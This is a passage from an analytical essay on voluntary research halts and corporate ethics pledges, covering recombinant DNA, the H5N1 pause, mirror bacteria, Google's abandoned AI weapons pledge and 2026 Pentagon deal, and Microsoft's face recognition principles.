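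The narrow agenda probably made agreement possible, since four days would not have been enough to settle the ethics of changing human heredity. But it also limited the scientists to the question they were best qualified to answer. Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a P3 laboratory, had other questions. In 1976 the city council asked for a local halt and appointed a citizens' board to study the matter. The board decided that the research could proceed with some extra safeguards, which the city made law in 1977. Bills to regulate the research nationally failed in Congress.

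The case of the Cambridge board partly supports both sides of the argument. Laypeople understood the issue and wanted more protection than the scientists had offered, as Kennedy might have expected. But they also let the work continue, so the scientists' decision to resume does not look like mere self-interest.

### The bird flu pause

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of patients with confirmed infections. That year two teams, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Centre in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, reported making H5N1 viruses that spread readily between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. In December a US biosecurity advisory board urged Science and Nature to leave key details out of the teams' papers.

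On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including both team leaders, announced a 60-day pause in some H5N1 research. According to CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012), they agreed not to do any work that led to H5N1 viruses more transmissible in mammals, and not to experiment with live viruses already known to spread between ferrets. They did not offer to hold back the two teams' papers, which the journals published in full a few months later.

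Fouchier acknowledged that the organizers feared the government would move to stop the research. This makes the pause less voluntary than the halt of 1974, and it may explain why the researchers wanted a short one. Anthony Fauci, whose NIH institute had sponsored both studies, said the researchers were worried about an open-ended moratorium. The 60-day pause came close to becoming one, because it lasted a year.

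By October 2012 the organizers were arguing, in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka, 2012), that researchers with their governments' approval should resume work. The following January, forty scientists declared the pause over in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2013). They wrote that they had wanted time to explain the benefits of the research, describe the safety measures and let governments review their policies. By then they had explained the benefits and the safety measures, and several governments had finished their reviews.

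None of those aims required anyone to find that the experiments were worth the risk. In CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013), Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the decision to end the moratorium "premature and irresponsible" because no independent body had weighed the risks against the benefits. An editorial in Nature also expressed regret at the lack of an independent analysis, although it credited the pause with closer scrutiny of the claimed benefits. Michael Osterholm, a member of the US advisory board, supported the research and trusted both teams, but he worried that less careful laboratories might repeat their work.

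Fouchier and colleagues also argued that a virus able to spread among mammals might emerge in nature anyway, so the benefits of studying one outweighed the risks. This is a version of the replacement problem in which evolution might produce the virus if scientists don't. But a natural outbreak would not make a laboratory escape any less harmful. The argument works only if the experiments help people prepare for the natural virus, and the two sides disagreed about how much they help.

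The signers could not end the pause everywhere, so they told colleagues not to restart in the United States, or elsewhere with US funding, until the US government had settled its conditions. Fouchier and Kawaoka both signed the letter, but their funding determined when each could go back to work. Fouchier expected to resume within weeks the part of his work that NIH did not fund, while Kawaoka had to wait.

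Later American halts worked by withholding funding from the start. In October 2014, after federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and flu samples, the White House suspended new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It asked researchers with other funding to pause voluntarily. The suspension ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for such projects. The government later approved new work by Fouchier and Kawaoka.

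In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on "dangerous gain-of-function research", which covers experiments that could make a pathogen deadlier or more contagious. The order ended federal funding for such work in China, Iran and other countries with inadequate oversight, and suspended it elsewhere until officials had written a new policy. Institutions that broke the new rules could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. The order only required officials to prepare a strategy for privately funded research, and to propose legislation if they lacked the authority to act.

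### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Living things build their DNA from right-handed units and their proteins from left-handed ones. In a mirror bacterium, every such molecule would be reversed. Chemists can already make some mirror proteins and stretches of mirror DNA, but nobody has made a mirror cell, and RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) estimates that one is 10 to 30 years away.

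The handedness matters because molecules recognize each other partly by shape, and a mirror molecule fits poorly with ordinary ones. In *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, published in Science in December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues described how mirror bacteria might evade the immune system. To start making antibodies, the body usually has to cut a foreign protein into fragments and display them to immune cells. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted the cutting and did not reliably trigger antibodies. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the immune system normally clears them, but mirror bacteria might go on multiplying. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them.

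A lack of food would not necessarily stop mirror bacteria either, because some nutrients have no handedness and E. coli can grow on these alone. Adamala and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis was uncertain, but they could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species.

The 38 authors, from nine countries, backed the article with a technical report of about 300 pages. Some had long hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. One, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, said in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that the applications that had drawn researchers to the field now terrified them. Mirror molecules make attractive drugs because the body is slow to attack them or break them down, but those properties would be dangerous in something that reproduces.

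*Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that in 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a group that wanted to design and build mirror cells. Chinese and European agencies had funded related work. Mirror cells were still a distant goal when researchers scaled back or abandoned these projects. The scientists who wrote the 2024 warning believe that nobody is now trying to make mirror bacteria.

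The scientists recommended that nobody try to create a mirror bacterium, and that governments and funders prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They wanted no new restrictions on research into individual mirror molecules that isn't intended to produce a mirror bacterium, and thought that most work on synthetic cells of normal handedness should continue.

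Adamala and colleagues wanted the halt to continue unless compelling evidence emerged that mirror life was not extraordinarily dangerous. They set no end date and put the burden of proof on whoever wants to start the work. Berg's committee had asked for a halt only until scientists had evaluated the hazards, and expected those scientists to meet within months. Adamala and colleagues also rejected the Asilomar remedy. Biologists could design a mirror bacterium that needs a nutrient found only in the laboratory, but once it existed, others could fairly easily remove that safeguard or build their own version without one.

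No scientific body or government has yet turned this into a formal moratorium. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Ireland he was disappointed, because he thought it was simple to promise not to do research that leads directly to mirror life. Instead, there is a growing set of refusals and statements. In November 2025 Renaissance Philanthropy, an American funder, explained why it would not fund research towards mirror organisms. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called in *Mirror Life* for a global forum to define red lines. Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

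An agreement between American and Chinese organizations may matter more, because laboratories in both countries work on mirror molecules. According to GCBR Organization Updates (2026), the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association jointly declared that nobody should ever create mirror organisms. Neither organization can force laboratories to comply, but a scientist in either country would find it harder to claim that only foreigners object.

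### Are the proposed limits too broad?

Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, who makes mirror molecules, thinks the campaign is far too early, given the state of the science. In *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*, Zhu (2025) wrote that his group took nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids. The group has been trying since 2016 to build a simplified mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, and is still years from success. A living mirror cell would need hundreds or thousands of different parts, all correctly folded and assembled.

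Zhu also questioned how well a mirror bacterium would evade the immune system. Its surface would carry sugar chains called glycans, whose handedness varies more in nature than that of proteins or DNA, so they might trigger an immune response. Fady has called for laboratory tests of the immune response, which can be done without building a mirror organism.

The charge that the 2024 article is too broad is only partly fair, because the article explicitly exempts most of the work that Zhu defends. Attendees at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) likewise saw large benefits and few risks in mirror molecules, which is compatible with a ban on mirror organisms. The real dispute is over what lies between mirror molecules and mirror organisms, above all the mirror ribosome. Zhu expects it to speed up drug discovery greatly. Fady would rather nobody made one,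 though he could accept its use outside cells if nobody ever put it into a cell.

Zhu instead proposes waiting until someone first assembles a self-replicating cell of normal handedness from biological parts. Governments would still have time to act then, because a mirror version would be much harder to make. Waiting would spare useful research and let regulators learn more before they write rules. However, it assumes that they could agree quickly, when laboratories would have more money and prestige invested in the next step. Banning only the mirror organism now has few drawbacks and seems compatible with postponing the decision on the mirror ribosome.

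### Why scientists kept to the halts, and whether companies would

All three halts involved work that few people could do. In 1974 several of the leading gene splicers sat on Berg's committee, and in 2012 the leaders of both teams behind the disputed experiments signed the pause. Scientists who stopped were unlikely to be replaced because the likeliest replacements had also promised to stop. A scientist who stops alone may also lose a discovery to a rival, whereas a collective halt only delays everyone's work.

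They also shared funders and had little income at stake. Gene splicing had no commercial products in 1974. Mirror bacteria might one day help manufacture mirror molecules for drugs, but Adamala and colleagues pointed out that there are other ways to make these molecules.

Gene splicing soon moved beyond academia. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, during the halt, and the patents eventually earned the universities about $255 million. In April 1976 Boyer, who had signed the Berg letter less than two years before, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech. NIH issued its guidelines that June, but the original version applied only to research that NIH supported (Congressional Research Service, 1982).

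The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA affected the race to make human insulin in bacteria. In 1977 academic researchers in San Francisco cloned the rat insulin gene with a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved plasmid. In 1978 a Harvard team had to travel to a high-containment laboratory at Porton Down, a British military research site, to try to clone the human gene. Genentech synthesized its human gene chemically, so the strict rules on human DNA did not apply, and announced success that September. As a private company, it did not have to follow the guidelines anyway.

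None of this caused a known disaster, and companies often followed the guidelines voluntarily. But the conditions that had made a halt easy to keep were disappearing. A company can profit from a result without publishing it, so outsiders may never learn that it broke a promise. Its money comes from investors and customers, who have no committee that can tell every rival to wait, and it can lose a market by delaying. AI developers also depend on money from investors and customers.

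Halting commercial work therefore requires measures that apply to companies as well as universities. Adamala and colleagues suggested new laws and proposed that governments consider monitoring purchases of the chemical units that laboratories use to make mirror DNA. Monitoring could cover any buyer, whoever paid for the research. Companies already have a stake in where the limits are set, since dozens of mirror molecules are being developed as drugs. Sven Klussmann, a biochemist who founded a drug company, said in remarks relayed by Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies* that "we should not restrict research too early". If a mirror ribosome made such drugs much cheaper to produce, promising not to build one would mean giving up far more than it does now.

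## Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance, 2018 to 2026

Unlike the gene-splicing researchers of 1974, Google has to consider investors, customers and rivals. In June 2018 it promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It dropped that promise in February 2025, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI models on classified networks for any lawful purpose.

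### The terms of the DeepMind sale

Google had made a related promise four years before the pledge. In January 2014 it bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, for about $600 million. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had spent much of the previous year negotiating the terms, according to *DeepMind and Google*. One term, Turner writes, was that nobody would use DeepMind's AI for military purposes or weapons. Google also agreed to set up an ethics board. The Guardian asked several times who sat on it. It got one answer on the record, in January 2016, when Hassabis said the board had convened and was internal.

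Once Google had bought DeepMind, it owned the company to which it had made the promise. This weakened the advantage that a promise to a seller should have over a statement on a website, which is that the seller can sue. DeepMind's founders could still object or leave, and they tried for years, unsuccessfully, to get the laboratory a separate legal structure. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group. The combined laboratory built Gemini, the family of models that Google's cloud division sells to businesses and governments. By then, a ban on military use of DeepMind's technology would have restricted Google's most important AI product.

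### Project Maven

In September 2017 Google won a contract to work on Project Maven, the Pentagon's first major attempt to use technology companies' AI. The military had 1,100 drones, which recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. The Pentagon wanted Google's software to find and label 38 classes of object in the footage. A year and a half after Google won the contract, The Intercept (2019) was still trying to find out what those classes were.

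Google described the work as "low-res object identification" and said its overall aim was to save lives. The Intercept reported that the program was meant to help analysts improve the targeting of air strikes against the Islamic State. These descriptions are compatible, because once the software labels a truck, the customer decides whether to use that information to spare it or to hit it.

Google had taken the contract through a little-known intermediary, ECS Federal, and most employees did not know about it. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer, drew attention to it in an internal blog post, according to AI Now Institute's *The Great Google Revolt*. Gizmodo and The Intercept made the contract public in March 2018. About 4,000 employees signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war". *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018)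 reported that about a dozen employees resigned and more than 1,000 academics signed a separate petition.

On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that Google would work on Maven until the 18-month contract ended in March 2019 and would not renew it. Executives had played the contract down as worth only $9 million, but The Intercept found that Google expected the work to grow to $250 million a year, which was still only about 0.2% of the annual revenue of its parent company, Alphabet.

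The academics had demanded that Google terminate its Maven contract. Google refused, saying that it "honors its contracts", and promised to meet its obligations in a way that would work for the Pentagon in the long term. This gave the Pentagon nine months to find other suppliers, which it did. By March 2019 Anduril, a defense startup, was connected to the program, and the data company Palantir later took over the main role. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that the US military used Maven to select targets in its 2026 war with Iran, with support from Anthropic's model Claude. Google's withdrawal did not stop the program, and there is little sign that it discouraged other companies for long.

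### Four exclusions and their qualifying words

Google published its AI Principles on 7 June 2018, six days after Greene's announcement. Pichai called them "concrete standards" that would govern research and affect business decisions. Most were general aims, such as avoiding unfair bias. The other four each described a kind of application that Google would not pursue, with qualifiers that narrowed the commitment.

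| What Google would not pursue | How the wording narrowed the exclusion |
|---|---|
| Technologies likely to cause overall harm | Google could go ahead despite a material risk if it believed the benefits would "substantially outweigh the risks" |
| Weapons and other technologies that injure people | Injury had to be the "principal purpose or implementation", or the technology had to facilitate it directly |
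| Technologies for surveillance | Only surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" |
| Technologies that contravene international law and human rights | The contravention had to be the technology's purpose, and only "widely accepted principles" counted |

Google would decide for itself whether a project fell under any of these. The weapons exclusion was clear enough for a missile guidance system, which has one main purpose. But Google could sell an army a cloud service or a language model without obviously breaking its pledge, because these have many uses. The exclusion may not even have covered Maven, since Google could have argued that the software's purpose was to label images and that military officers decided what to do with the labels. Castelino noted at the time that the principles might not prevent another project like Maven.

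Google's pledge allowed it to keep working for the military. On the day the principles came out, its cloud division said it would continue to offer the armed forces cybersecurity, office software and healthcare tools. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, still welcomed the pledge, and the campaign urged Google to support a treaty against fully autonomous weapons.

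In July 2018 DeepMind signed a public pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Hassabis, his co-founder Shane Legg and Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, signed as individuals. The signatories promised to "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of such weapons. This pledge is narrower than Google's because it does not cover weapons that a person controls, but it is stricter because it applies whatever a technology's principal purpose. "Support" could plausibly cover selling a general-purpose model to someone who puts it in a weapon, though the pledge has no enforcement procedure.

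### JEDI, and the return to defense work

The principles had their first public test in October 2018, when Google dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Google was unsure whether the contract would fit its AI Principles, and it lacked some certifications for the work. It also objected to the Pentagon's plan to choose a single supplier and said it would have bid for parts of the work if several companies could share it (Detrick, 2018, *Google Passes on a $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Contract*).

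That makes it hard to attribute the decision to the principles. A bidder that lacks the certifications for part of a winner-takes-all contract is likely to lose, so it gives up little by leaving, and citing ethics looks better than admitting to a weak bid. Google may also have had a real concern, since a sole supplier could not choose which military programs its cloud would serve. Critics pointed out that Google was then developing Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, which was hard to reconcile with its stated concern for human rights.

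Later events support the commercial explanation. The Pentagon canceled JEDI in 2021 and replaced it with a contract worth up to $9 billion, which it divided among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in December 2022. Google, which had wanted a shared contract, took the work without having changed its principles.

In 2021 Google and Amazon also won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud services to the Israeli government. Google has said the contract is not aimed at classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. In *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, Biddle (2026) says the contract provides advanced AI tools to Israel's military and its leading weapons makers. Much of this dispute is about how the customer uses a general service, which the weapons exclusion was poorly suited to settle.

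Nimbus also limited Google's ability to withdraw. A lawyer for Israel's finance ministry said in 2021 that the contract barred the companies from shutting down services in response to a boycott campaign. Unlike Schelling's house buyer, who restricted his own options, Google was restricted by its customer and could not easily leave, even if its staff or its principles later required it to.

In April 2024 Google fired dozens of employees after staff held sit-ins at its offices against Nimbus. In May about 200 people at Google DeepMind, roughly 5% of its staff, signed a letter urging the company to drop its military contracts, as Nover reported. They also asked for a review of how military customers used DeepMind's technology and for a new body to oversee that use. Three months later Google had taken no decisive action, according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military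 and defense contracts*.

### Google removes the exclusions

On 4 February 2025 Google deleted all four exclusions. The Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025) reported that Google instead promised "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its work in line with users' goals, social responsibility, and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. The new text describes how Google will make decisions instead of naming things it will not do, so an outsider who learns that Google has helped to build a weapon can no longer point to a broken promise.

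Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, gave the company's reasons in Google's *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had developed rapidly since 2018, from a niche research subject to a technology in everyday use. They also cited a global competition for AI leadership. They argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that supports goals including national security.

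The spread of AI is a fair reason to rewrite the exclusions, since a rule about a technology's principal purpose does not suit one with thousands of purposes, but it does not explain why Google needed no limit at all on weapons. Competition is a stronger reason, because if authoritarian states are building military AI, a democracy whose best laboratories refuse to help may be less able to defend itself. But this applies mainly to weapons. Democracies should be able to defend themselves without surveillance that violates international norms, so competition is not an obvious reason to delete the promise not to assist it.

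Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch wrote that the change showed why voluntary principles are no substitute for binding law. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, also criticized the reversal. The post was especially awkward for Hassabis, who had negotiated the 2014 terms and signed the 2018 pledge. Google's managers had written the exclusions and could remove them without consulting anyone. When an outside company pressed the University of Bremen for a similar change, the university's elected senate had to vote on it and kept the civil clause.

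Google's military business then grew quickly. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed AI contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Biddle later obtained more than 400 pages of the paperwork through a lawsuit (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). The companies had agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting", and all four contracts provided for a two-way exchange of information with the military.

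In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an AI service for its staff that ran on Gemini. By June 2026 it had 1.5 million daily users, up from 80,000 at launch (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). Staff used it for unclassified work, much of which was presumably office work of a kind the 2018 principles had explicitly allowed.

### The drone-swarm contest

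Google still turned down some military work. Early in 2026 it entered a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop software that would turn a commander's spoken words, such as "left", into digital instructions for swarms of autonomous drones. Its entry was among the successful submissions, but on 11 February, a few weeks after submitting it, Google told the government that it was leaving. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) revealed the withdrawal in April and reported that, according to internal records, it followed an ethics review.

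Google officially attributed its withdrawal to a lack of "resourcing". If the ethics review was decisive, Google hid a principled refusal behind a business excuse. Over JEDI, critics had suspected it of using principles to hide a business reason. The excuse could have helped Google avoid retaliation from the Pentagon, which was then threatening to punish Anthropic for insisting on ethical limits. But hiding the refusal would also have prevented other companies from following Google's example and its own employees from citing it as a precedent.

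The review also suggests that Google was still applying something like the deleted weapons exclusion. Software for commanding drone swarms has an obvious military purpose, whereas Gemini is a general product. *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*, which Google updated a week after the exit, described how the company was applying its current principles to products and research. Those principles do not mention weapons, so the public cannot know what rule the reviewers used or whether managers could overrule them.

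### The classified agreement

In a memo of 9 January, the Pentagon gave its AI suppliers 180 days to accept an "any lawful use" term, which lets a government customer use a system for anything the law permits. By February it was pressing them to agree. Inside Google, Turner and others tried to prevent a deal on those terms. Turner says senior managers kept assuring him that Google's leaders cared about the same issues and would not sign one.

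The New York Times reported in March that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven in 2018. Dean and other Google researchers had just signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, which added to the worry that Google might back out again. The 2018 withdrawal thus still made some officials trust Google less eight years later, and it may have given the company a commercial reason to show that it would now be a dependable supplier.

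On Monday 27 April more than 600 employees, including over 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, sent Pichai a letter urging him to refuse all classified work. About a third of the signers withheld their names for fear of retaliation, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. The signers argued that on classified networks harmful uses could occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". They wanted a rule Google could enforce by itself, since it would know whether it had accepted classified work even if it could not know what the military did with Gemini.

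Google signed the deal at four o'clock that afternoon, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg (*Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026). The letter came too late to influence the negotiations, which were complete or nearly so by then. Google did not announce the deal to its staff, and Turner learned of it from a group chat shortly before midnight.

The agreement amends an existing contract and gives the Pentagon access to Gemini through an API, the interface that lets a customer's own software use a model. The military may use it for "any lawful government purpose". The full text is secret, and the known wording comes mainly from The Information, a technology news site. Three provisions matter most:

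- The parties agree that they do not intend the system for mass surveillance at home or for autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human oversight and control", and that it "should not be used for" either purpose.
- Google has no right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions about operations.
- Google must help to adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

### Why lawyers doubt that the safety wording binds

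Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told The Decoder's source that "should not be used for" is not legally binding. Google uses the phrase to signal that it would not welcome such a use, but the Pentagon would not breach the contract by going ahead. A binding clause would use "shall not" and set out the consequences of a breach.

The condition about human oversight is also loose. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, observed that oversight can be "appropriate" even if no person approves each strike after the system identifies a target and before the order to fire. A lawful-use term would also allow a form of mass surveillance that many people would expect it to exclude. Government agencies in the United States can buy personal data from commercial brokers, and a model could combine it into a detailed picture of someone's life. Existing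 law permits this, according to legal experts cited in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026).

A company that cannot monitor a classified network could still train its model to refuse certain requests. The provision on filters weakens this protection, because Google has agreed to help change such safeguards on request. OpenAI, which signed its own classified agreement in February, says it kept full control of its safety systems. Bullock thought that OpenAI's contract also seemed to contain a real guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance, although he cautioned that unpublished parts might undermine it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, judged Google's terms "strictly weaker" on the available evidence.

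The contract papers that Biddle obtained in September include OpenAI's February amendment, which has a section on "System Oversight" that the government blacked out entirely. None of the released Google papers has such a section, but the release did not include Google's classified agreement, so the April deal may contain oversight terms that are not public.

The 25-page framework that Turner proposed would have required human control over each use of force and banned the use of AI to turn bulk data into profiles of people who were not already under investigation. A neutral auditor acceptable to both sides would have checked compliance. If a customer insisted on "all lawful use", Google would have asked to see the legal memoranda explaining why the customer's intended uses were lawful, and could then have declined some of them. Experts in military and surveillance law thought the draft was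 workable and suggested improvements. The Pentagon might not have accepted it, given its reaction when Anthropic asked for less.

### Google's defense of the deal

Google told the Washington Examiner that it was proud to be one of many companies providing AI for national security, including for logistics, cybersecurity, translation for diplomats, vehicle and ship maintenance, and the defense of critical infrastructure. It said that providing access to its commercial models on standard industry terms was a responsible approach. It also said it still shared a broad consensus against using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight.

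The examples are reasonable, and most of the military's work probably does look like this. But they describe what Google expects, and the employees were worried about what Google had permitted. A contract limited to logistics, cybersecurity and translation would have addressed much of their concern, but the Pentagon wanted one without such limits.

Pentagon officials made a better argument for the deal during their dispute with Anthropic. They said they did not want to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or use fully autonomous weapons, but would not let a private company have the final say over military operations. In a democracy, elected officials and courts should decide how the armed forces fight, and a company's chief executive has no mandate to do so. This is a good reason for Google not to seek a veto over individual missions, but a weaker reason to sell without conditions, because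 the government can still buy elsewhere or build its own system if a supplier declines to sell for a particular use. The argument also relies on the law to set the limits, and the law on AI surveillance has large gaps.

A DeepMind researcher who opposed the deal conceded that models like Gemini are too large and slow to run on a drone. But the researcher worried that if companies handed over general-purpose models on these terms now, they would find it hard to get stricter terms for more capable systems later.

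### After the signing

The number of signatures grew to about 1,000, but Google has announced no change to the agreement. In a memo, managers told staff that the company "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to. AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026) reports that a week after Google signed the agreement, DeepMind employees in Britain asked the company to recognize two unions, partly to end Israeli and American military use of its AI.

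According to *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026), a Google director resigned in June over the Pentagon deal. Turner published an account of his own departure that summer. In October the research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned over the Pentagon agreement and Nimbus. She had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing electricity efficiently through power grids. She had stopped working the day after news of the April deal, using sick leave and holiday. She told Biddle that she could not stay at a company that was going to help kill people.

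In August, Dean, by then Google's chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project, left to start a company with colleagues. Of all the departures, his could have hurt Google most. Turner had hoped that Dean would threaten to resign before the deal, because he thought Google would pay more attention to one irreplaceable person than to a hundred ordinary engineers. Pichai held several meetings to try to keep the group, which suggests that Turner was right about Dean's importance. But nothing public connects Dean's exit to the Pentagon, and by August it was too late for the threat he might have made in March. Turner credits him with honoring the 2018 pledge in the end, though the evidence for this is weak, since Dean spoke of wanting the freedom of a startup.

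Meanwhile, Google lost its exclusive position on GenAI.mil on 31 August, when the Pentagon added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). If Google withdrew now, its military users could switch to another model on the same service.

### What changed between 2018 and 2026

The Next Web argues that the Maven protest succeeded because Google could easily afford to lose a few million dollars, whereas the market for classified AI is now worth tens of billions. The market's size may well have influenced Google, but the contracts are not evidence that it had become dependent on the military. Maven's expected $250 million a year was about 0.2% of Alphabet's revenue. The 2025 contract, at its maximum of $200 million, would be about 0.05% of a year's revenue now, so Google could afford to refuse that sum more easily than in 2018.

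Google sells to many parts of the federal government and was fighting the Justice Department's antitrust cases, which Turner cited when he warned colleagues that Google would give in. When Google left Maven in 2018, the Pentagon simply found other suppliers. In 2026 the Pentagon responded to Anthropic's refusal by designating the company a supply chain risk, which threatened its business with every defense contractor. Google's managers could see what had happened to Anthropic, and by refusing, Google now risked losing far more than the contract.

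Competition had also increased. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted lawful-use terms, and in the week Google signed, the Pentagon announced agreements with Google and six other companies. Google could reasonably think that its refusal would not keep AI off classified networks. But refusing alongside Anthropic could have been more effective than Anthropic refusing alone, because a government can punish one supplier more easily than two of the best. Turner urged Google to stand with Anthropic for this reason, though a joint refusal was much less likely once OpenAI had signed.

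Employees had less influence in 2026 than in 2018. About 4,000 signatures in 2018 represented nearly 5% of Alphabet's workforce, while 600 in 2026 represented about 0.3% of a workforce more than twice as large. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organizing harder. Layoffs had made workers more cautious, and managers hoped that AI might replace some of them. These percentages slightly exaggerate the decline, because the 2026 signers included many senior people and AI researchers. But employees in 2026 also had less time, because they learned the terms of the new agreement after Google had signed it, while the Maven contract still had months to run and needed renewal when employees protested.

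Managers had also changed their views. In 2018 they presented Maven as a small contract and accepted that weapons were off limits. By 2025 Hassabis and Manyika were writing that companies should help democracies with national security, a view that became more common after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. It is hard to tell how much of this change came from conviction and how much from wanting to enter the national security market. Either way, removing the exclusions made the 2026 decision easier. Critics could accuse Google of abandoning an old promise, but that criticism had mostly died down a year before the contract. Only DeepMind's 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons remained, and Google could say it had not agreed to support such weapons.

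Google's two decisions of early 2026 help to separate these influences. The company had the same managers, staff and rivals when it left the drone contest in February as when it signed the classified agreement in April. The comparison is imperfect because one project involved weapons more plainly than the other. But Google could leave the contest quietly, with an excuse about resources, whereas the Pentagon had set a deadline for accepting its lawful-use terms and had punished the one company that openly refused them.

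## Microsoft's refusals over face recognition and military surveillance

When Google agreed to put Gemini on classified networks, it accepted that it would rarely find out how the military used the model. Microsoft has had the same difficulty with customers whose work was less secret. A company can only withdraw from misuse it knows about, and how much Microsoft knew depended heavily on what it was selling. Police forces that wanted its face recognition software told it their plans, so it could decline. In 2025, Microsoft learned from reporters that an Israeli intelligence unit was apparently storing Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers.

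### Six principles for face recognition

Face recognition software compares a face in a picture with stored photographs of known people. In December 2018 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced six principles for selling it and asked governments to start regulating it in 2019. Microsoft's *Facial recognition* warned of a "commercial race to the bottom" in which companies would have to choose between social responsibility and market success. Microsoft wanted a law that would let police use the software to track a particular person in public only with a court order or in an emergency that threatened death or serious injury.

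Most of the principles Microsoft (2018) listed were promises to try or encourage something. The company would strive for fairness, for example, and encourage its customers to keep people in control of important decisions. Only two principles ruled anything out. Microsoft would prohibit unlawful discrimination in its terms of service, and it would not deploy the software for police surveillance that it believed would put democratic freedoms at risk. Microsoft itself would judge what these exclusions covered, as Google did with those it had published six months earlier.

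Smith described some of Microsoft's early decisions at a Stanford conference in April 2019 (Claims Journal, 2019). A Californian police force had wanted face recognition software in officers' cars and body cameras to scan the face of everyone they pulled over. Microsoft refused because the software had been trained mostly on pictures of white men, so police would have questioned more innocent women and members of minorities. It also declined to put face recognition on cameras across the capital of a country that Freedom House, a nonprofit, rates as not free. It did supply the software to an American prison, where it thought the use would be limited and would improve safety.

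Microsoft's objection to the police request was about accuracy, so it would weaken as the software improved. Four months earlier, the company had boasted that its algorithms were among the most accurate of 127 in a government test. Greater accuracy would strengthen the objection to the city cameras, since the software would be better at picking out protesters.

Microsoft would not name the customers it had turned down, so outsiders could not check its account. Refusing was fairly easy in both cases because the buyers had described what they wanted to do. Axon, which makes police body cameras, could likewise rule out face matching on its own products that June, on the advice of its ethics board.

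### AnyVision

Also in June 2019, Microsoft's venture fund joined a $74 million investment in AnyVision, an Israeli face recognition company that agreed to follow Microsoft's six principles. In October NBC News reported that the Israeli military was using AnyVision's software to watch Palestinians in the West Bank. Microsoft hired Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, and his law firm, Covington & Burling, to investigate.

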